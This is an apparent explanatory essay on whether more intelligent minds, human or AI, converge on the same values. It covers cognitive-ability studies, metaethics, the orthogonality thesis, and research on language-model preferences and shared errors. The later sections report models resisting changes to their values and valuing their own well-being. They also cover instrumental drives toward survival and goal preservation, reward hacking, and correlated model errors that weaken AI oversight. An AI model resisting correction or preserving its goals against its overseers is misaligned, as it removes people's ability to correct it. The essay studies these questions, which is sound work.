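Whether people of higher cognitive ability agree with each other more or less than other people do depends on the society. For example, if they are slightly less likely to believe in God, they will be more evenly split than others in a country where nearly everyone believes, and more united than others in a country where most people don't.

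Cognitive ability is also weakly linked to people's average moral views. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies of British adults by Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates, published in *Intelligence*. In the first, 463 people completed a questionnaire on how much they cared about six moral concerns (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity), then took verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning tests about two weeks later. In the second, 857 people did both in one session. In both studies, people with higher cognitive ability tended to give modestly less weight to all six concerns. Higher verbal ability was additionally linked to giving less weight to purity.

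This seems to conflict with the Australian survey mentioned at the start, in which more intelligent people valued benevolence and universalism more. Both findings could be right if more intelligent people rank kindness above tradition but express every moral view less strongly. Some people also tend to agree with questionnaire statements whatever their content. If people with lower test scores do this more, they will seem to hold stronger moral views of every kind.

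Zakharin and Bates suggest that analytical thinking may weaken moral intuitions, but their data can't show which causes which. The finding also concerns the average strength of people's moral views. Those views might become more alike simply because everyone cared less about everything. But able people could also have weaker concerns on average and still differ widely over which matter most.

### Very able people who want different things

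Researchers can examine whether high ability brings similar values by studying people who all have it. The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. It has followed several thousand Americans who did exceptionally well on university entrance tests at about age 13. Most were in the top 1% for their age in mathematical or verbal reasoning.

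In 1996, David Lubinski and colleagues reported how 203 intellectually gifted people had answered a values questionnaire at 13 and again at 33. The questionnaire asks people to choose between six kinds of value: theoretical, economic, political, aesthetic, social and religious. The participants did not settle on a single set of priorities, and their differences partly lasted. The average correlation between their scores on each value at the two ages was 0.37.

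These differences helped predict what people later studied. In a 1999 study of 432 participants, test scores at age 13 accounted for about 10% of the variation in their later degree subjects, and the values questionnaire accounted for another 13%. People with very similar abilities had chosen different fields, some in science and others in the humanities.

A follow-up published in 2014 surveyed 1,037 men and 613 women who had been in the top 1% in mathematics as children and were now around 50. On average, the men cared more about full-time work, high income and making an impact, while the women cared more about flexible hours, close relationships and their communities. Both groups were generally satisfied with their lives, so it's hard to argue that either was wrong about what it wanted.

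These studies show that people in the top 1% of ability can still want noticeably different things, and continue to do so for decades. They don't show that very able people's values vary as much as everyone else's, because they didn't give the same questions to ordinary people and compare the spread of answers. The values questionnaire also forces people to rank their priorities, so it would show differences even among people who cared a great deal about all six values.

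Some of these differences may be instrumental. One person might choose a high income to support a family, and another might choose research because they think it will cure a disease, but both could have the same final values. The questionnaires don't include enough follow-up questions to establish whether they do. People also differ in temperament, opportunities and social expectations, all of which affect what they say they want.

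### Schooling and social setting

Able people spend longer in education, which gives them more contact with particular ideas and with each other. The American study that followed people from age 17 found that intelligence predicted progressive views only after college. If that holds more widely, part of the link between ability and social liberalism comes from going to college rather than directly from ability.

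Attempts to separate the effects of intelligence and education statistically have given mixed results. Caplan and Miller found that much of education's apparent effect on economic beliefs was due to intelligence, and Zuckerman and colleagues found no support for the idea that education explains the link between intelligence and religiosity. But if intelligence leads people to stay in education and education changes their views, controlling for education also removes some of the effect of intelligence. Researchers who don't control for it may attribute the influence of teachers and classmates to intelligence.

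Comparing countries helps because an argument that is sound in one country should be sound in another. In 2018, Will Gervais and colleagues tested whether people who scored higher on cognitive reflection were less religious, using 3,461 people in 13 countries. The link appeared in the combined data but was robust in only three countries. Reflection by itself is therefore unlikely to reliably lead people to reject religion. In some places, able people may hear more arguments against religion or face weaker social penalties for accepting them.

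How researchers recruit people can also distort these comparisons. Online panels contain few people with very low test scores, and this narrower range of ability makes the relationship between ability and views look weaker than it is. The panels may also attract unusually thoughtful people, which can make agreement look more common than it is in the wider population.

### Human ability covers a narrow range

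Studies of people can cover only a small part of the possible range of intelligence. People have similar brains, bodies and emotions, and grow up depending on others. These similarities may give them some shared values regardless of their intelligence. They could also keep people disagreeing, for example by making nearly everyone care about belonging to a group. A mind with a different makeup and upbringing might neither share those values nor care about belonging.

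The correlations above are also a poor basis for extrapolation. A correlation of −0.20 predicts that someone four standard deviations above average in ability, about one person in 30,000, will be 0.8 standard deviations less religious than average. Extending the same line to a mind 20 standard deviations above average predicts a shift of four standard deviations, but nobody has observed anyone in that range, and the scale may be meaningless there.

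The relationship between cognitive ability and agreement also does not have to be linear. In Kahan and colleagues' skin-cream task, numeracy made little difference until people were well above average. In the experiment with paired workers drawing evidence from the same urn, people who reasoned better were closer to the truth but did not agree more with each other, even though perfect reasoners would have agreed completely. Human studies could therefore miss convergence that begins only above the human range of ability.

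## Would better reasoning lead every mind to the same values?

Nobody can survey minds far more intelligent than any human, so claims about what they would value rest mostly on philosophical argument. The argument that they would all come to share the same values combines three claims: there are moral truths, intelligent minds discover them, and believing them changes what a mind wants. The online essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* makes a version of this argument and concludes that such minds are likely to be moral.

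| Claim | Who denies it | What they expect of very intelligent minds |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants | Moral antirealists | They have no such truths to discover, so any agreement has another cause |
| Intelligence finds these truths | Moral sceptics, and people who think good reasoning from bad starting points leads to bad conclusions | They may be confidently wrong about morality |
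| Believing a moral truth changes what one wants | Externalists, who think someone can judge an act wrong and not care | They may agree about what is right, but only some of them will do it |

Many philosophers accept moral realism but reject internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate by their nature. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites the 2020 survey of philosophers, in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 45% favoured the opposing view, externalism. If opinions on the two questions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

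The whole chain is also less likely than any of its parts. Someone who gave each claim a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all three together a 34% chance. Even if all three claims were true, moral behaviour might not follow, because other motives can outweigh a moral one. A person can sincerely believe that they should give more to charity, feel some pull to do it, and still spend the money on a new car.

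### Would fully rational people want the same things?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith tried to derive shared desires from reason. He defined a fully rational person as someone who has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, deliberates correctly, and has desires that fit together. He claimed that people have reasons for action only if all fully rational people would want the same things, and he was fairly optimistic that they would. He thought that rational people want what they believe to be desirable, so when good arguments change those beliefs, their desires change too.

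"Everyone" here means every possible being. Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that if all the people who happen to exist wanted only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident. People in another possible world might all want something else.

Smith treated a person's tastes as part of their circumstances, so on his view differences in taste don't refute convergence. No argument will make everyone prefer beer to wine, but a beer drinker can agree that someone who prefers wine has a reason to go to the bar with good wine.

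In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) accepts that this may work for tastes but points out that people also have *ideals*, which they don't want to depend on their preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, who drew this distinction, was willing to eat spinach if he came to like it, but not to be cruel if he came to like cruelty. Smith's rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share all their ideals, including personal ones, such as always dressing fashionably, that people don't think reason requires. Sobel sees no good argument that they would. He also finds it absurd that a person might have no reason to avoid pain just because other rational beings wanted different things.

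Such a demanding standard is hard to meet. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith has no adequate answer to Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who may be fully rational and still not want to give up crime. In *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, Lenman questions whether morality needs the standard, since people can be committed to moral principles without expecting every rational agent to accept them.

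Smith now agrees that his 1994 argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each work to make their moral beliefs coherent and carefully consider the other's arguments. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, while Shcanlon ends up with a theory based on principles that people could justify to each other. If there is a single right answer, at least one of them must have started from bad premises. But nobody can say whose premises are bad without already knowing what is desirable, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

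Smith has since made a different argument. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for being a good one. A good parasite, for example, succeeds in living off its host. He argues that "agent" is also such a kind, and that the standard for a good agent implies the same moral obligations for every being that can reflect on its reasons. David Enoch has objected to arguments of this type that someone could ask why they should care about being a good agent, and be content to be something slightly different from an agent. The objection is particularly serious for convergence because a powerful mind could understand the standard perfectly and have no wish to meet it.

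### The coherent Caligula

Sharon Street thinks that what people have reason to do depends on the values they already hold. She considers Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants to make other people suffer, knows all the relevant facts and makes no mistakes in reasoning. On Street's view, he has reason to torture people, however horrifying everyone else finds it, and nothing in his own outlook gives him a reason to stop.

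She also uses Caligula against moral realists, who hold that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's values. Even if such truths exist, Caligula is as coherent as the realist and just as sure of himself, and so is a person who cares only about counting blades of grass. Countless such outlooks are possible. In a passage quoted in *Moral lottery* (2011), Street compares the realist to someone who insists, without independent evidence, that they have won the New York Lottery.

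The philosopher Richard Chappell objects there to the comparison with a lottery, because every lottery ticket is equally likely to win. A realist who is already certain that torturing people for fun is wrong has no reason to think Caligula's view is as likely to be true as their own. This may be a fair defence of the realist's confidence, but it doesn't support the case for convergence. If people are right about torture because they started from the right values, then Caligula, who started from different ones, may never reach the same view by thinking harder.

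### Do the main moral theories agree?

Derek Parfit was more hopeful. In 1984, he argued that belief in God had held back moral reasoning for most of history and that non-religious ethics was still very young, so nobody could yet predict whether people would come to agree about it as they do about mathematics. In *On What Matters* (2011), he went further, arguing that the best versions of three rival theories condemn the same acts. One theory comes from Kant, another evaluates rules by their consequences, and the third is based on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

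The theories agree only after Parfit has revised them. *Responses* (Parfit, 2017) considers a principle that requires doctors to give one person 20 more years of life instead of giving 1,000 other people five more years each. If each person's objection counts separately, the principle might survive, because no one in the larger group would lose as much as that one person. Parfit argues that the 1,000 people can reject it together, because they would lose 5,000 years between them. He also lets people reject a principle because it would make things go much worse overall. Both changes bring this theory closer to one that judges by consequences, but supporters of the original version may not accept them.

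There is little sign that Parfit persuaded the profession. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, nine years after his book was published, the three main approaches to ethics still had roughly equal support. Even if these theories agreed, we could not infer what a mind that accepted none of them would value.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and final goals are independent. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An artificial agent could therefore be extremely intelligent and want nothing except to calculate digits of pi or count the grains of sand on Boracay.

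The thesis gets some support from David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, an agent could learn every moral truth and still not want to follow any of them. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

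Defining intelligence this way also avoids a dispute about rationality. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains, except that he is indifferent to any he will have on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday, which Parfit considered irrational. Street has defended the man's indifference, though she points out that one version of him would be in a strange position. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), if his preferences changed at midnight, his earlier self would be in conflict with his Tuesday self. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be very good at planning whether or not he is rational.

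Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down can't function. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complex to use, and defends two narrower claims:

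- Highly intelligent agents with almost any other final goal can exist.
- Knowing that an agent is highly intelligent tells you very little about what its final goals are.

His argument for the first claim starts with an imaginary agent that has unlimited computing power and some goal G. The agent must design a machine that could exist in the real world and would pursue G as effectively as possible. If the agent can succeed, an intelligent machine with goal G is possible, even though the agent itself is not. Anyone who denies that such a machine is possible has to say that the agent must fail, and that a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong wish to build the machine must fail too.

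Armstrong also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent system that does nothing but answer questions accurately. If people could build one, they could connect it to an ordinary machine with goal G. The machine would query the oracle about the results of each possible action and choose the best one for G. The combined system would be superintelligent and pursue G, whatever G was. This argument is strong if the ability to predict can be separated from caring about particular things. The best critics of the thesis doubt that minds usually develop the two separately.

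### Possible or likely?

Even if minds with every combination of intelligence and goals are possible, the processes that actually produce intelligent minds may give most of them decent values. Similarly, a pack of cards can be in any order, but a new one nearly always comes in the same order. Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments are mainly about which combinations are possible. Bostrom adds that his thesis doesn't make every combination equally easy to build, though he thinks a simple goal such as calculating pi would probably be easier to build into an AI than human values.

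Peter Railton, one of the critics Dung discusses, suggests that learning what matters morally and learning about the rest of the world depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, a system that learned to understand the world well would normally learn to respond to moral considerations too, and it might be hard to remove that response without damaging its other abilities. Railton doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

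*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* summarises Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon's objection to combining the orthogonality thesis with the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control. They think the second claim requires intelligence in a broad sense, which would include the human ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. By their reasoning, a mind that could outwit humanity at everything else should also be able to see that filling the universe with paperclips is pointless.

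Dung replies that being able to reconsider a goal is different from wanting to. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and still have no motive to act on them. In a shorter summary with the same title, Dung compares such a system to a footballer who wants his team to win. The footballer has a reason not to start supporting the other side, because his own team would then be less likely to win. A system that wants only paperclips likewise has a reason to keep wanting them.

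This argument works well against Müller and Cannon but less well against Railton. It assumes that the system already has a fixed final goal, whereas Railton's suggestion is about how a system gets its goals while it learns. Dung's best answer to Railton draws on reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding some results and not others. Researchers can reward almost anything and still get a system that is very good at earning the reward. Some systems, for example, have learned to collect points in a video game by moving endlessly in circles instead of playing as intended. But Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need, and he says the argument may not apply to systems trained in other ways.

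Olle Häggström describes a more direct way that intelligence could lead to morality. If there are knowable moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and if internalism is true, it would then be motivated to follow them. Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor might give excellent ethical advice and be completely unmoved by it. A strict internalist would accept that such a professor could exist, but would say that he doesn't sincerely judge anything to be wrong. Likewise, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, internalism would imply only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

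There is therefore a strong case that an intelligent mind could have terrible values. How likely such minds are depends on how they are made, not on how intelligence is defined. People cite famous scientists as evidence on both sides. Dung cites Aaronson's observation that very few of the greatest scientists supported the Nazis, while Armstrong lists scientists who did terrible things, such as Shirō Ishii and Ted Kaczynski. Neither set of examples is a fair sample. Many of the scientists who opposed the Nazis had also lost their jobs under the regime because they were Jewish, so they had a reason to oppose it that was unrelated to intelligence.

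### Why different goals lead to the same plans

Minds with different final goals may still behave alike in some ways. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence* and gives five examples of what would help an agent achieve almost any goal: surviving, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and gaining resources. More intelligent agents are more likely to notice that these things are useful, so the convergence should increase with intelligence.

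Even a modest goal can have this effect. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using more resources to check that there are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by checking and has no other use for the resources, it has no reason to stop.

This is not moral agreement, and it can cause conflict. An agent that wants to compute digits of pi and one that wants to make paperclips may want the same iron. Sobel makes a related point with two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves. Their desires are the same in one sense, but only one of them can get that slice.

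Instrumental convergence also gives agents a reason not to converge on final values. The paperclip maker and the pi calculator would each try to keep their own goal from changing, and greater intelligence would help them do it. Bostrom allows for exceptions. People sometimes choose to change what they value, as when someone decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. An agent might also make honouring its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, because nobody would deal with it otherwise. If many agents did so, their final values would become more alike, but because of pressure from trading partners rather than the discovery of a moral truth. An agent with no rivals or partners would not face that pressure.

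### What if everyone had time and perfect advice?

Perhaps people disagree about values because ethics is too hard for human brains, and would agree if their brains were better. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider this in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), where they ask whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, or *WAM-convergence*. "Good conditions" means that nothing else, such as human extinction or an early irreversible decision, prevents this.

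WAM-convergence requires people to be motivated to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose Alice wants to help the poor because she believes that is best. If she would carry on just the same after learning that something else was better, she cares about the poor but lacks the motive that WAM-convergence requires. Moorhouse and MacAskill think few people have this motive today.

"Convergence and Compromise" gives reasons to doubt that there would be widespread, accurate and motivational convergence (WAM-convergence) on moral views, whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people don't want to follow it. On an externalist view, where moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate, people could learn the truth and not care. On an internalist view, where they do, people might prefer not to find out, like someone who avoids conversations about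 how much they should give to charity.

If there are no such truths, people can still ask what they themselves would value after ideal reflection. But they would have to choose how to reflect, such as how much to trust their first intuitions and how far to let their values change. Different choices could lead them to different values even if none of them made a mistake. Two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would still need to agree on which experiences are the happiest and what kinds of mind can have them.

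Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think present agreement shows that people's values would converge. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want would both cure malaria. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for endless bliss without any particular desires, which the second might consider almost worthless. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and views that are close now may not stay close after much more of it.

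Superintelligent advisers would correct factual errors and expose bad reasoning, which might settle many disputes. But people would choose their advisers, and politicians today usually pick ones who share their outlook, then ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether those aims are wrong. Greater wealth would not necessarily make people devote themselves to the good either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of what their wealth could earn at a 5% return.

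Moorhouse and MacAskill think broad convergence and almost no convergence are both more plausible than the view, held by some people, that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems. They think shared human preferences are too vague to bring all humans to exactly the same view. If something else did, it would probably affect other minds too. It might be overwhelmingly strong arguments, or something about pleasure that makes anyone who feels it believe it is good.

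Their pessimism depends on the assumption that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so that small differences in values could mean missing nearly all of it. If many different futures would be almost as good as the best one, rough agreement would be enough, and shared human preferences might provide it.

### Trade instead of agreement

People with different values can sometimes all get most of what they want without agreeing. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to recycle in exchange for Annie not littering, and both will think the world is better for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such *moral trade* is a more promising route to a very good future than agreement. It could work even if very few people had the right values, perhaps only one in a million.

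How much each side gains from trade depends on what it wants. Suppose one group wants a pleasant, familiar society in the Milky Way and doesn't care about other galaxies, while another wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't mind where it is. If the first group gets the Milky Way and the second gets everything else, both have nearly all they want. But if both groups want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes, trade may do little better than dividing the galaxies between them. Groups can sometimes avoid this by finding something that satisfies both. For example, a group that values bliss and one that values wisdom could create people who are both blissful and wise.

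Trade also requires enforceable deals, and power spread widely enough that people with good values have something to offer. If a few people control everything, probably none of them will hold the right view.

Threats could be worse than a failure to trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses, and caring more about animals makes him easier to exploit. Even rare threats could do great damage if people carried them out. Suppose 99% of resources go to good things, 1% goes to carrying out threats, and each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The total is then 99 − 100 = −1, so the future is worse than nothing. Greater intelligence might help people enforce fair deals, but it could also help them make more effective threats.

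### Does moral progress show minds converging?

Some philosophers think history shows that reasoning has changed human values. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* discusses Michael Huemer's 2016 version of this argument. Huemer points out that attitudes to slavery, torture, war, colonialism and women's right to vote have become more liberal over a long period in nearly every country, and that the change has sped up in the last two centuries. He thinks the simplest explanation is that liberal views are correct and that people have gradually used reasoning to overcome the biases that kept them from seeing this, which is similar to how agreement among physicists is usually explained.

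However, people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to truth. Hassan mentions Muzafer Sherif's experiment from the 1930s, in which people in a dark room judged how far a spot of light moved, though it was actually still. Their estimates differed at first but became more alike when they judged in a group. People may also give in to a skilled speaker, or to a majority that controls the schools and courts.

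Power has clearly changed some moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890, its president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Many countries abolished slavery partly because Britain pressed them to. Industrial economies may also have favoured liberal values, and countries that trade with each other have reasons to adopt similar ones.

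These explanations account better for the spread of liberal views than for their origin. British pressure can explain why other countries gave up slavery, but not why so many people in Britain had turned against it. Huemer could say that moral insight came first and power then spread it. But societies that adopted a view under pressure add little evidence that it is correct. Sobel therefore asks for cases where very different cultures came to agree because of facts and good arguments. He finds none in Smith's version of the historical argument, and a list of countries that have abolished slavery doesn't provide any either.

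People today are also poor judges of whether values have improved, because the history they are judging shaped their own values. Someone who wanted to maximize happiness might see losses as well as gains. Factory farms, for example, did not exist in 1900 but were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025.

The treatment of animals also provides a rough test of Huemer's explanation. Workers, women and colonised peoples could organise, strike and argue for themselves, but animals can't. If moral insight were the main cause of progress, the treatment of animals should have improved along with the treatment of people. It should have lagged behind if progress depended largely on wronged groups gaining the power to object. Support for animal rights has grown, which is some evidence for insight, but the number of animals in factory farms has also grown enormously.

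## Do more capable AI models come to think and value alike?

AI language models already differ enormously in ability, so comparing them can help show whether more capable models think and value alike. Researchers can give every model the same test, repeat a question hundreds of times, and sometimes inspect the calculations behind an answer. They cannot yet question a mind far beyond human intelligence about what it wants.

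The drawback is that the models have a lot in common besides ability, because developers build most of them in a similar way. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, which produces a *base model*. Different companies' collections overlap. In *instruction tuning*, developers then train the model on examples of requests and good answers, and they usually go on to reward it for answers that people prefer or that are correct. Two strong models may therefore agree because they have discovered the same truth or because they have absorbed the same text more thoroughly than weaker models did. Studies of people have a similar but smaller problem, because able adults have often taken the same courses.

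### Do their preferences become more alike?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the preferences of 23 models over 500 short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed each model two descriptions at a time and made it choose one. They asked each question with the options in both orders, so that a habit of choosing option A would cancel out.

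They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers for how much a model wants each outcome, that would best explain its choices. Because models don't always give the same answer, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If x has an average utility of 1.0 and y has 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.6), so the model should choose x about 73% of the time.

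Utility functions fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. For the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three random outcomes was below 1%.

To compare two models, Mazeika and colleagues calculated the *cosine similarity* of their lists of utilities, which is 1 if the lists have the same pattern, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. They found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, had more similar utilities. The standard deviation of utilities among models with similar scores also fell as scores rose. This measures spread directly at each level of ability, which most of the human studies don't do.

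Mazeika and colleagues call this *utility convergence*. They hypothesize that its main cause is pretraining on overlapping data, and they don't attribute it to moral insight.

Noise could also explain part of the trend. Suppose two weak models have identical underlying preferences, but half of the variation in their measured utilities is random. Their similarity would be about 0.5. If noise made up only a tenth of the variation in stronger models, similarity would rise to about 0.9 even though the underlying preferences were the same. Weaker models were less decisive and less consistent, so they may have had fewer settled preferences rather than different ones.

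Some of the values found in these models are clearly unwise. OpenAI's GPT-4o was willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed. Bostrom's theory of instrumental convergence predicts that agents with almost any goals will resist having them changed, so this opposition isn't a sign that the models' values are good.

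### How stable are these preferences?

If a model's preferences depend on how someone asks, two models may agree in one setting and disagree in another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 outcomes, asking for each choice either on its own or as part of writing a news article, school essay, Reddit post or video script.

The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But on average, 61% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other differed by a factor of about 2.5 between settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, but for none of them in the news, Reddit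 and plain settings.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model tested, was the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but greater capability evidently doesn't guarantee more stable values.

These results also suggest being cautious about utility convergence. Almost anyone would rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt. If a list contains many such easy comparisons, two models can have very similar utilities while disagreeing about most of the hard ones.

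Harder comparisons reveal more inconsistency. MINT Research looks for cases where a model chooses A over B, but then chooses B over an improved version of A. It concludes that language models are still some way from being fully coherent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely contradicted themselves about risk and reward, but that an option's position and the other options on offer affected their choices when neither should have mattered.

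A model's stated preferences also don't always predict what it does. According to *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), earlier work found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Utility convergence is therefore good evidence that stronger models answer a certain kind of question more similarly, but weaker evidence that they have the same final values.

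### Do they form the same concepts?

A year earlier, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar idea about beliefs and concepts in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They suggested that different AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Images and text are like the shadows, and models trained on either may be learning to represent what casts them.

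A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its *representation*. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model, and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model. They counted how many of the ten captions belonged to the ten images. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks also had representations more similar to one another's.

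"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" offers an explanation for convergence among AI models that resembles the optimistic thesis about human intelligence. It argues that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that can do more have fewer ways to differ. Larger models are also more likely to reach the best representation, if one exists.

Later tests have narrowed the claim considerably. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures give larger models higher similarity scores even when no real similarity exists. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper networks allow more comparisons, so a high score by chance is more likely. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their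 images, and measured how much similarity remained.

After this correction, the correlation between language ability and a common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Stronger models do seem to be more alike in which things they place close together, though not in how close they place them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, objected that 1,024 images are too few for a proper test, because two models may pick the same neighbour only when the set contains nothing closer. When the researchers increased the set to 15 million images, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Two image models, or two language models, still overlapped by 35% to 62%. The original upward trend also did not continue among recent language models ranked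 by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because an image's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger collection, which makes the test stricter. Koepke and colleagues' own results partly support this, since the overlap stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. Image and language models seem to agree about broad categories but organise the details differently.

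Even if two models shared every concept and agreed completely about what the world is like, they could still have different goals, as the orthogonality thesis allows.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

If models agreed only because they had found the truth, they should have no special tendency to agree when they are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

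| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if they chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models' errors overlapped more when the models came from the same company, and also when both were more accurate. On Helm, the regression implies that two models from different companies would choose the same wrong answer about 52% of the time if both were one standard deviation below average in accuracy, and about 74% of the time if both were one standard deviation above.

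Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that removes the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. Their measure of similarity is 0 when two models agree no more than expected from their accuracy, and 1 when they agree completely. If two models each got 90% of four-option questions right, independently, and chose wrong answers at random, they would agree on about 81% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, a simplified version of the measure gives about 0.46. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

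This is nearly the reverse of the pattern among radiologists and forecasters, where the best performers gave similar answers and the poor ones made different mistakes. The strong models also agree on correct answers, but accuracy can't explain why they choose the same wrong ones.

Two features of the test could make the trend with accuracy look stronger than it is. The questions that strong models still get wrong may have one especially tempting wrong answer, which would also mislead independent experts. The answer key may also be wrong on some questions, so that good models are marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. These explanations are less likely to account for all of the excess in shared errors, since almost every pair of models, including weak pairs, shared more wrong answers than chance would predict.

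Shared mistakes are a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another, whatever causes them. Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and still found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Agreement among five AI models can therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among five equally accurate, independent people.

### Agreement where there is no right answer

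Questions of taste are a cleaner test because they have no single correct answer for models to converge on. In *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), 105 models from more than twenty developers answered 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each in one word. They named oak 95% of the time. When asked to "Pick a word", they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

Parikh compared 20 of the categories with an earlier study of American students. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The comparison is rough, since the students had listed as many examples as they could. They were also a narrow group, and a broader one would probably have varied more.

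The models' favourite answer matched the most common one in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories, so they weren't simply choosing the most common word. Asking for originality did little to make their answers more varied. In an earlier round with 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" produced durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%.

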